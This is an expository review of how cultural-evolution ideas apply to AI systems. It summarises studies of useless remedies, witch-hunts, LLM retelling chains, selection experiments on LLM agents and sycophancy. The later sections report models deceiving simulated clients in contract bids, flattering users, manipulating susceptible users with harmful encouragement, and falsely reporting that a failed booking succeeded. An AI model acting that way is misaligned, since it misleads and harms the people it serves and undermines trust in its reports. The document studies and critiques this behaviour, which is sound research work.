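Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, looked for an explanation of useless remedies that doesn't require anyone to prefer them. People have treated leprosy with a drink made from rotting snakes, and syphilis by eating a vulture. In the model, sick people learn a remedy by seeing other people use it. They keep using it until they recover, die or give up. The average number of people who learn the remedy from one user is

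*w* = *a* / (μ + ν + σ + τ + η)

- *a* is the number of people a sick user converts per year.
- μ is the ordinary death rate, and ν is the extra death rate from the disease.
- σ is the rate at which people recover naturally.
- τ is the remedy's effect on recovery. It is positive if the remedy works, zero if it does nothing and negative if it delays recovery.
- η is the rate at which people give up on the remedy, which falls as recovery gets faster: η = ρ*e*<sup>−*k*(σ + τ)</sup>. Here ρ is the highest possible rate of giving up, and *k* sets how strongly recovery affects it.

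The formula has the same structure as *R*<sub>0</sub> for a pathogen, but harm can lengthen the time available for spreading instead of shortening it. A remedy that delays recovery keeps its users ill for longer, so others have more time to see them using it and copy it. People lose patience with the harmful remedy, which limits its spread.

In the paper's main example, an untreated illness lasts two months on average, and a sick user converts 12 people a year. The table applies the formula to three remedies. The last column uses an extended version in which people keep displaying the remedy after they recover and convert others at a tenth of the earlier rate.

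| Effect on speed of recovery | Recoveries per year (σ + τ) | Rate of giving up per year (η) | Converts if only the sick display it | Converts if recovered users do too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 3 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None | 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Doubles it | 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.3 |

If people display a remedy only while they are sick, a useless remedy spreads better than a harmful or an effective one. People give up on the harmful remedy too quickly, and the effective one cures its users before many others have seen them take it. A remedy keeps spreading only if each user converts more than one other person on average, and users of the harmful and effective remedies convert only about one.

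The useless remedy spreads best because Tanaka and colleagues chose a rate of abandoning remedies that would produce this result. If people abandoned remedies half as readily, the best spreader would be a harmful remedy that lengthened the average illness from 2 months to about 2.6. If they abandoned them twice as readily, an effective remedy would spread best.

The last column shows how easily the result can reverse. Someone who has recovered may keep using and recommending an effective remedy for years, so it spreads far better than the useless one even though healthy users convert few people per month. Illnesses that keep coming back also tend to favour effective remedies, since people who recover get more chances to display them, though a remedy that prevents relapses reduces those chances.

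The model also assumes that people can't tell how well a remedy has worked for others. Tanaka and colleagues think this is realistic, because an observer rarely knows whether a patient would have recovered anyway. If people could tell, only effective remedies would spread. Tanaka and colleagues expect fewer useless techniques for finding food, since anyone can see how much food a technique produces.

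The paper rejects some rival explanations. Copying the majority might preserve a remedy that used to work, but there is no sign that healing crystals ever worked. Copying prestigious people doesn't explain much either, because doctors have generally campaigned against such treatments. These objections are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test its own explanation against records of how real remedies spread.

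The same thing could happen with AI products that people use to deal with a problem. Suppose two companion apps attract lonely people, but only one helps its users make friends. Those users may stop needing the app, while users of the other app keep paying for it and mentioning it online. The less helpful app could then spread further, unless people who have made friends keep recommending the one that helped them.

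### Parasites of the mind

Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) argue in *Parasites of the Mind* that certain systems of false belief resemble parasites, because cultural evolution has shaped them in ways that work against the people who hold them. They don't count every practice that lowers people's biological fitness as a parasite, and they reject the view that all culture consists of "selfish memes", Dawkins's name for cultural items that exist because they are good at getting copied.

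The main example in *'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) is the European witch-hunts, which killed tens of thousands of people between about 1430 and 1750. Hofhuis and Boudry point out that beliefs about witches seem almost designed to keep the hunts going. People believed that witches met at night-time gatherings called sabbats, so interrogators demanded the names of others who had been there. People also believed that witches could fly, so accusations could reach distant towns. And they thought such an exceptional crime justified torture, which produced confessions and more names. But historians have found no group that planned all this or gained much from it.

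Hofhuis and Boudry attribute the apparent design to selection. Around 1590, an enormous witch hunt in and around the German city of Trier killed hundreds of people, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. Suspects in earlier trials had usually named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in this hunt named 60. The hunt was a disaster for the region but also sensational news. Pamphlets, sermons and a handbook by a local bishop carried the region's ideas across Europe, where they contributed to other large hunts.

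In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who believed in sabbats at all tended to imagine a modest dance with a few witches. Trials there seldom led to more than a few executions, so they attracted less attention. The deaths therefore helped the deadlier ideas spread further, whereas under the trade-off hypothesis a host's death limits a pathogen's spread.

The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the witch-hunts to argue that memes explain nothing and that we need to look at people's motives instead. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that the persecutors were sincerely afraid, but fear doesn't explain how the beliefs became so good at producing more trials. Deliberate design doesn't seem to be enough either. Heinrich Kramer published a famous manual in 1487 to promote witch-hunting, yet he barely mentioned the sabbat, which would have been very useful for that purpose. After the manual appeared,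 there was a long lull in the hunts.

This account is plausible, but it rests on a few famous hunts. Nobody can tell from these how many large hunts inspired no others. A stronger test would compare many towns, including ones whose trials historians rarely discuss.

Hofhuis and Boudry also compare the milder witch hunts after the 1630s to pathogens that become less lethal. Pathogens don't reliably become less lethal, however, and the hunts seem to have declined largely because people began to resist them and criticise the legal procedures, which is closer to hosts becoming resistant than to a parasite becoming milder.

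One can accept Boudry's view of witch beliefs and still doubt that AI will become selfish. On this account, nobody could select witch beliefs for being safe, whereas companies can choose which chatbots to develop.

### Copying ideas or rebuilding them

Witch beliefs may also have needed less copying than Hofhuis and Boudry suppose. *The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny, 2024) describes how people in many small-scale societies blame death and other misfortunes on somebody's hidden malice. This belief seems to do far more harm than good. If people are generally inclined to think this way, similar beliefs could arise repeatedly even if no one version spread especially well.

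The anthropologist Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people rarely copy an idea exactly. Someone who retells *Cinderella* remembers parts of it and reconstructs the rest, yet most versions still have a wicked stepmother and a pumpkin coach. Sperber calls such stable forms "cultural attractors". They last because many people's changes lead towards them, even when no copy is accurate.

If people change ideas this much, selection may have little effect, because the differences between variants disappear before they can accumulate. Acerbi and Mesoudi think that people both copy ideas and reconstruct them. Parents usually give a baby an existing name without changing it, so names can undergo selection. Stories depend more on reconstruction. Experiments are needed to determine which process matters more in a particular case.

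In systems built on language models, a program can copy a prompt exactly, but a model that summarises a page or rewrites somebody's instructions produces a new version each time.

### Stories retold by language models

Psychologists study retelling with a version of the telephone game, in which each person hears a story from the previous person and passes it on. Researchers have given the same task to language models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that a model's retellings showed several human-like preferences, including ones for gender stereotypes, social information and threats, according to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024).

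Perez and colleagues tested six language models on 20 texts written by people. They told the models in each chain to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and they ran every combination of text, model and instruction five times, which gave 100 chains for each model and instruction. At each step they measured the text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, difficulty and length.

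To detect an attractor, they compared each property at the end of the chain with its value at the start:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

If the slope is zero, every text ends at the same value, regardless of where it started. With a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 400 characters, a text of 200 characters would end at 440 and one of 2,000 at 800, so a tenfold difference would shrink to less than twofold.

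Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Fine-tuning could change an attractor's strength and position. The texts' properties late in the chain often differed significantly from those after one step. A developer who checks only single answers could therefore miss a small bias that grows large when models keep rewriting each other's text.

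Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one study they began with a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details through 100 steps. They repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. Basic names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared.

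Their other studies found that very confident and very hesitant texts both became moderately confident, and that emotional language became milder. In human retelling, by contrast, emotional content tends to have an advantage. The softening of emotional language also seems somewhat at odds with the preference for threats that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, though the studies used different models, texts and instructions.

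Instructions could explain a good deal of Ghafouri and Ferrara's results, because they asked each model to share the important parts of the message, which encourages it to leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) replicates another telephone-game study, using 20 texts and chains of 15 models. It compares three sets of instructions, one without any mention of accuracy, to separate the models' own tendencies from the effects of the prompt.

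People who read the stories after 100 retellings found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well. If people share what looks credible, they may favour the less informative version. The chains show how models change what they copy, but they didn't test what people would share, because every text went on to the next model whether or not anyone liked it. Finding out which versions spread would require experiments in which some versions survive and replace others.

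### When AI carries culture

Retelling is only one way AI could change culture. In a 2023 review, Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines produce or help to spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their argument that AI affects all three parts of cultural evolution, because it creates new variants, such as strategies for games, chatbots pass on what they have learned, and recommendation systems influence whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people select among algorithms, so culture and AI can shape each other.

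People keep using some of the strategies that machines discover. After the program AlphaGo surprised experts with an unusual move in a 2016 match, human players of the board game Go became more inventive and played better. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) studied this in the laboratory, with populations of eight players over five generations. Fifteen populations included three machines in the first generation, and fifteen others had only people. The machines had a lasting effect when they found strategies that people rarely discover but can easily learn and teach. If a strategy is useful but too hard to learn, people may have to keep relying on the machine.

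*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reliance could remove an old limit on how much a culture can harm its people. Until recently, an idea could survive only if people learned it and passed it on, so a culture that destroyed its people would also destroy itself. If AI systems can store, change and transmit culture, it no longer needs human carriers and may spread even if it harms people.

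The change the argument describes is real, but the old limit was never very strong. It only stops ideas from killing or disabling too many of the people who would pass them on. Witch beliefs depended entirely on human carriers and still spread for generations, because most people who heard about a hunt were not its victims.

In the retelling chains, text remained coherent after passing through a hundred models without a person reading it. The text became blander, and nothing suggests that it became more dangerous to people. It could become more dangerous if some versions led AI systems to make more copies than other versions did.

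People may also keep more influence than the argument suggests. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes that language models change how often people encounter particular words and phrases, while people still decide which ones to use. A model's output adds to what people normally hear and read, so it can make a word much more common in what they read without making anyone say it.

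Han cites research by Yakura and colleagues, which found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. In an experiment, people who came across a word in conversation with an AI also became more likely to use it later. But "delve", a word closely associated with ChatGPT, has since become less common in several kinds of podcast. People may have started to avoid it because it sounded like AI, or come across it less often because newer models used it less.

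Han makes four predictions that could help separate these explanations. The more strongly a model prefers a word, the more that word should spread among people. When a new version of the model prefers different words, people's usage should follow after a delay. If models write with less variety than people, those who read a lot of model output should become more alike in how they write or speak. Finally, words that people recognise as typical of AI should stop spreading or decline, even if models use them as much as before.

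### Where cultural models and virulence theory disagree

According to virulence theory, harm ends an infection sooner, but the model of useless remedies predicts that a product will keep its users longer if it fails to solve their problem, until they lose patience. Researchers could test this by following people who use a chatbot for loneliness or anxiety and recording whether those who improve leave sooner and whether they still recommend it afterwards. They would need to measure improvement because length of use alone would make an unhelpful chatbot look successful.

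In the simplest models of disease, a strain with a higher *R*<sub>0</sub> can take over even if it starts with one infected host. But if people copy the majority, as in some models of cultural evolution, a better chatbot may fail because few people use it yet, while a worse one stays popular. Getting a large group of people to switch together might then do more to spread the better chatbot than improving it further.

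Publicity can also reverse the usual effect of harm, as it did in Trier. A shocking story about a chatbot could lead more people to try the prompt involved, although it could also lead the company to block that prompt.

The idea of cultural attractors is perhaps the most useful in practice, because it affects how developers would remove a harmful pattern of text. If the pattern survives by copying, deleting enough copies should make it rare. If it is an attractor, meaning that models tend to produce it from many different starting points, it will come back after every copy is gone, and developers would have to change the model or the instructions that lead it there. The same would apply to a persona that a model readily adopts without being shown an earlier example. Developers could distinguish the two cases by giving a model unrelated starting texts that contain no trace of the pattern and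 seeing whether it appears.

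## Experiments that put language models under selection

The retelling chains involved no selection, but other experiments include it. In some, agents that lose money disappear. In others, messages that win over an audience shape what a model writes next. Researchers can run these experiments several times, change what they reward, and see which traits become common.

### Parasites among simple programs

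Biologists ran similar experiments on much simpler programs long before language models existed. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes what evolved in one of them, Tierra, which began with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random errors changed some of the copies. One changed bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce an offspring of only 45 instructions, without the copying code. The offspring reproduced by running its neighbours' copying instructions.

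Some hosts evolved immunity to these parasites, and some parasites evolved a way round it. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only with help from similar neighbours, and cheats just 27 instructions long then exploited this cooperation.

Tierra's parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used a similar system, Avida, and programmed each successful parasite to take 80% of its host's processor time. Hosts lived by performing logical operations, and a parasite could infect only hosts that shared one of its own operations, so performing an unusual operation helped a host. The hardest operation evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in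 none of the 50 without. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, Avida's free-living programs cannot evolve into pathogens, so the system can't show how parasites arise.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many other cases in which evolving programs exploited bugs or thwarted their researchers' intentions. In the experiments on language models, the researchers' software does the copying, whereas Tierra's programs copied themselves. The language model experiments are therefore all breeder scenarios, even when the only breeder is a payment rule.

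### A market for arithmetic

The simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026 comes closest to natural selection. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each had its own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each question). In each round, the agents got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it instead paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

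An agent whose balance fell below zero was removed. Its replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same language model rewrote the prompt, with a general instruction to vary the text. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was given the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan to win.

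At first, the average agent in either market was heading for bankruptcy. In the accuracy market, it got 37% of answers right and lost about 215 units a round (100 earned, minus 63% of 500). In the token market, it wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round. To break even, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

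The table shows the averages over ten runs of each market, and of the neutral version in which agents disappeared at random.

| | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all versions | 37–38% | 309–312 | 20 |
| Round 25, accuracy market | 94% | 443 | 5.1 |
| Round 25, token market | 10% | 160 | 1.3 |
| Round 25, random survival | 67% | 383 | 6.7 |

Some of the surviving prompts in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and "Double-check your calculations". One in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". Selection was especially harsh in the token market, where every final agent descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. Even in the last round, the average agent there spent about 60 units more than it earned.

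### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market charged for long answers and did not penalise wrong ones. Claude had no separate space for reasoning in this experiment, so it had to do any working in its answer, and a prompt that shortened the answer usually removed the working too. Accuracy and token use were strongly correlated (0.82) across all 1,751 agents. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait, which changed because it was tied to token use, the trait under selection. In terms of the Price equation, accurate agents left fewer descendants because they tended to write more.

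The link between the two traits was about equally strong in all three versions of the experiment, so it comes from the model. A model that could multiply large numbers without writing anything down might have responded to the same charge with short, correct answers. Predicting a market's side effects would therefore require knowing which traits go together in the models being sold. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a link that researchers already understood, but others are harder to foresee. For example, earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

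Accuracy also rose to 67% in the neutral version, perhaps by chance or because of the rewriting, so comparing a market's results only with its starting level can be misleading. That comparison overstates the effect of selection in the accuracy market, where accuracy rose 57 percentage points, from 37% to 94%, but ended only 27 points above the neutral version. It understates the effect in the token market, where accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below the neutral version.

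These differences are only rough estimates of the effect of selection. The neutral version replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74, so rewriting had more chances to change the neutral population. It is also unclear whether selection lengthened the answers in the accuracy market, because 443 tokens is not significantly more than 383.

The agents in the token market took a fee and gave almost nothing useful in return. This resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, although none of them was pursuing its own interests. They could survive because the imaginary customer paid for any answer. Pilgrim and colleagues think that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where people check it, but in many areas people can't or don't bother.

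### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for customers, voters and social media users by training individual models rather than evolving a population. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

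This process selects among messages, but no model goes bankrupt or leaves descendants. It is closer to training a chatbot on its users' ratings.

El and Zou measured success by how often each trained model beat its original version on new material, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They measured harm by asking GPT-4o to check each message against its source for a particular problem. After training, for example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The table gives the results for text feedback, with the share of harmful messages before and after training.

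| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
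| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's best-known figures sound more dramatic because they are relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is about three more false posts per hundred from Qwen, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024 from Llama. The Llama increase is smaller than the measurement error, since GPT-4o's estimate of the original Llama's rate of misleading pitches ranged from 1.8% to 2.5% when El and Zou repeated the check.

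The paper's abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from a version of Llama trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. When compared within the same model, the results in the table still support El and Zou's conclusion, but less strongly.

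Some checks against human judgement support the method. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. People also agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 18 of 20 sampled messages for each kind of harm except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. On average, the models' win rates rose at least as much as before, and so did populist rhetoric and misrepresentation. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In the original experiment, Llama's social media posts had become more popular and more truthful. Competing for approval evidently doesn't always make models more harmful, and the result depends partly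 on what the audience likes.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs a website within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder would take 21 days and the other would charge $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client and is given only the bidders' statements. It also plays an auditor, which is given the bidders' true abilities and counts their false claims.

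After a session, an agent learned whether it had won, thought about why, and rewrote its own instructions once. This is one agent learning from experience, with no selection among agents, although Ying and colleagues call it self-evolution.

When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Deception increased much less because it was already common. The agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before learning and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of turns with a false claim rose more clearly, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

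Learning therefore made deception more frequent but did not create it. The experiment also doesn't support the paper's claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace by spreading once almost every agent uses it. Testing that claim would require putting a few honest agents into a population of deceivers.

The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret because most contracts seem to have had no winner before learning. At that stage, no model won more than 10% of contracts as the first bidder or 4% as the second, although the client was instructed to choose one of the two.

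In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues advised some agents to win without lying and others to deceive. Deceptive strategies worked better in new scenarios. Qwen won every new contract with them, but only 67% when advised to be honest. However, agents advised to be honest still made many false claims. Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session, compared with about 3.7 after learning without advice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a truthful bidder could compete.

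### Users who copy successful users

Agents can also harm one another by using up a shared resource. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users with AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be selfish or considerate of the group. The models had written hundreds of strategies in advance as short programs, so the simulation could run for 2,000 generations without calling the models again.

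In one of the three games, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 units, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who contributes a unit gets only half of it back in a group of four, and about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64.

After each generation, every user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and attitude. The probability of copying was

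1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*p* − *q*)</sup>)

where *p* is the peer's payoff and *q* the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer who was ahead by the whole scale 73% of the time. Occasional random changes kept rare combinations in play.

This fairly weak preference for success had a large effect. In groups of 64, selfish users made up 81–91% of the population by the end, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), these populations scored only 4–23%. Users kept copying those who did better than them, although almost everyone would have done better in a more considerate population.

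Groups of four did much better, scoring 57–91%, and in one game most users were considerate. Willis and colleagues think this is because small groups sometimes consist entirely of considerate users, who do well together, so other users copy them. If half of all users are considerate, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of considerate users, but practically no groups of 64 will.

The simulation assumes that users know how well their peers are doing, and it leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Players know how many others cooperated in earlier rounds but not which ones, so they can't refuse to help a particular cheat.

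*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which twelve agents took turns giving money to one another. The recipient got twice what the donor gave, and the donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

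Cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose began with average donations of 50–54%, while the other two began with 44% and 47%, so chance differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

All three models faced the same rule for survival, but they may have passed on the advice differently. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from this bias in passing on advice and how much from selection. A version with random survival, like the one in the arithmetic market, would have helped to separate the two effects.

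### How the designs compare

The five experiments all involve competition, but only three of them have a population in which some variants replace others.

| Experiment | What varied | What was inherited | Who or what selected | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | System prompts | Rewritten prompts of profitable agents | Payments and bankruptcy | Wrong answers |
| Messages for audiences | Messages from one model | Nothing, but preferred messages changed the model's weights | Simulated audience | False or dangerous content |
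| Bids for contracts | One agent's instructions before and after learning | The agent's own rewritten instructions | No selection among agents, but a simulated client chose the winning bid | False claims |
| Assistants in social dilemmas | Model and attitude | Both, when a user copied a peer | Simulated users, by payoff | Lower total payoff |
| Gifts between agents | Strategies | Advice from survivors | Researchers' rule that the richest half survive | No separate measure, only the loss of cooperation |

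The arithmetic market experiment gives the clearest evidence that the selected trait depends on the payment rule, because its two markets started with the same kind of population and ended with opposite traits. The other experiments rewarded success without specifying how to achieve it, so the outcome depended more on the models and the judges. That may be why the results changed with the audience in one experiment and with the model in another.

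The experiments can't show which payment rules real markets follow, because the researchers chose the rules. The researchers also left out much of what might limit harm. The imaginary customers could not demand refunds, warn others or leave for good after learning that an agent had misled them. The experiments therefore don't test whether harm limits spread, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. In real markets, companies that provide models can also block some kinds of training. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

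Real customers usually care about both price and quality, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that charges for tokens and fines wrong answers. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how large the fine would have to be to favour accurate agents. A typical agent from the end of the accuracy market would pay 443 units for tokens and 6% of the fine per round, while one from the token market would pay 160 units and 90% of the fine. The agent from the accuracy market would do better if the fine were more than about 340 units, or about 3,400 if customers noticed only one wrong answer in ten.

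## Traits that users reward

In the experiments on language models, researchers decided what to reward, but companies have to find out what real users want. They can ask people to compare two answers, count how many users return the next day, or see who is still paying a year later. These measures may favour different systems. For example, someone who enjoys a chatbot's praise may return the next day, then leave months later after following its bad advice.

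Much of the research is about sycophancy because it's an obvious example of a trait that could both please users and harm them.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, so if people prefer answers that agree with them, this training would make chatbots more agreeable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

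They then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. When a user stated a common misconception, the model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder questions. Honest answers can therefore compete with agreeing ones if people can follow the explanation.

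Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It applied this method to three datasets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
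|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Users had a weak preference for agreement overall, and it was often strongest when they were right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. For the same kind of claim, the difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

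The Chatbot Arena result matters for selection because users there usually choose between two different models, much as customers do. They also judge replies to their own questions, and people may find it harder to welcome criticism of themselves than of others. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because some of the study's categories had little more than 100 comparisons.

### Flattery and the intention to return

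In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested flattery directly, also using disputes between people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

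They then ran three experiments, two of which had appeared in a 2025 preprint, with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement, compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

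| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, repeated (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the repeated experiment, half the participants believed a person had written the reply. They trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

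Under the trade-off hypothesis, harm limits a pathogen's spread. But the chatbot replies that did more harm also made people more willing to come back. One reason is that some of the harm falls on the friend or relative who never gets an apology and has no say in which chatbot the user opens. Another is that users may not notice any harm. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

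The experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, so they don't show that people seek out flattery. Participants may only have wanted to avoid disapproval, in which case a neutral chatbot might keep as many users as a flattering one. This is hard to test because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Cheng and colleagues also asked about intentions right after a single interaction, and people don't always do what they intend.

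### Learning whom to please

El and Zou's models mostly became a little less truthful when they competed for the approval of a simulated audience. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if only a few audience members reward harmful answers. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' approval or disapproval of its replies.

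In one setting, simulated users told the model about a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a minority approved of encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training on user approval can favour a model that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose that 60% of users, susceptible or not, approve of honest advice, while 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the rest approve of harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that encourages everyone gets 11.6% approval. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest gets 60.6%, compared with 60% for one that is always honest, so a developer looking at average approval would see a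 small improvement.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped these lies, but the original model then began to talk users out of booking.

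Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. The descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when Williams and colleagues left out the obvious hints.

More recent work suggests that widely used models do adjust their agreement to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions that invited them to agree with a fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% of cases) than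 when the user seemed open to it (14%).

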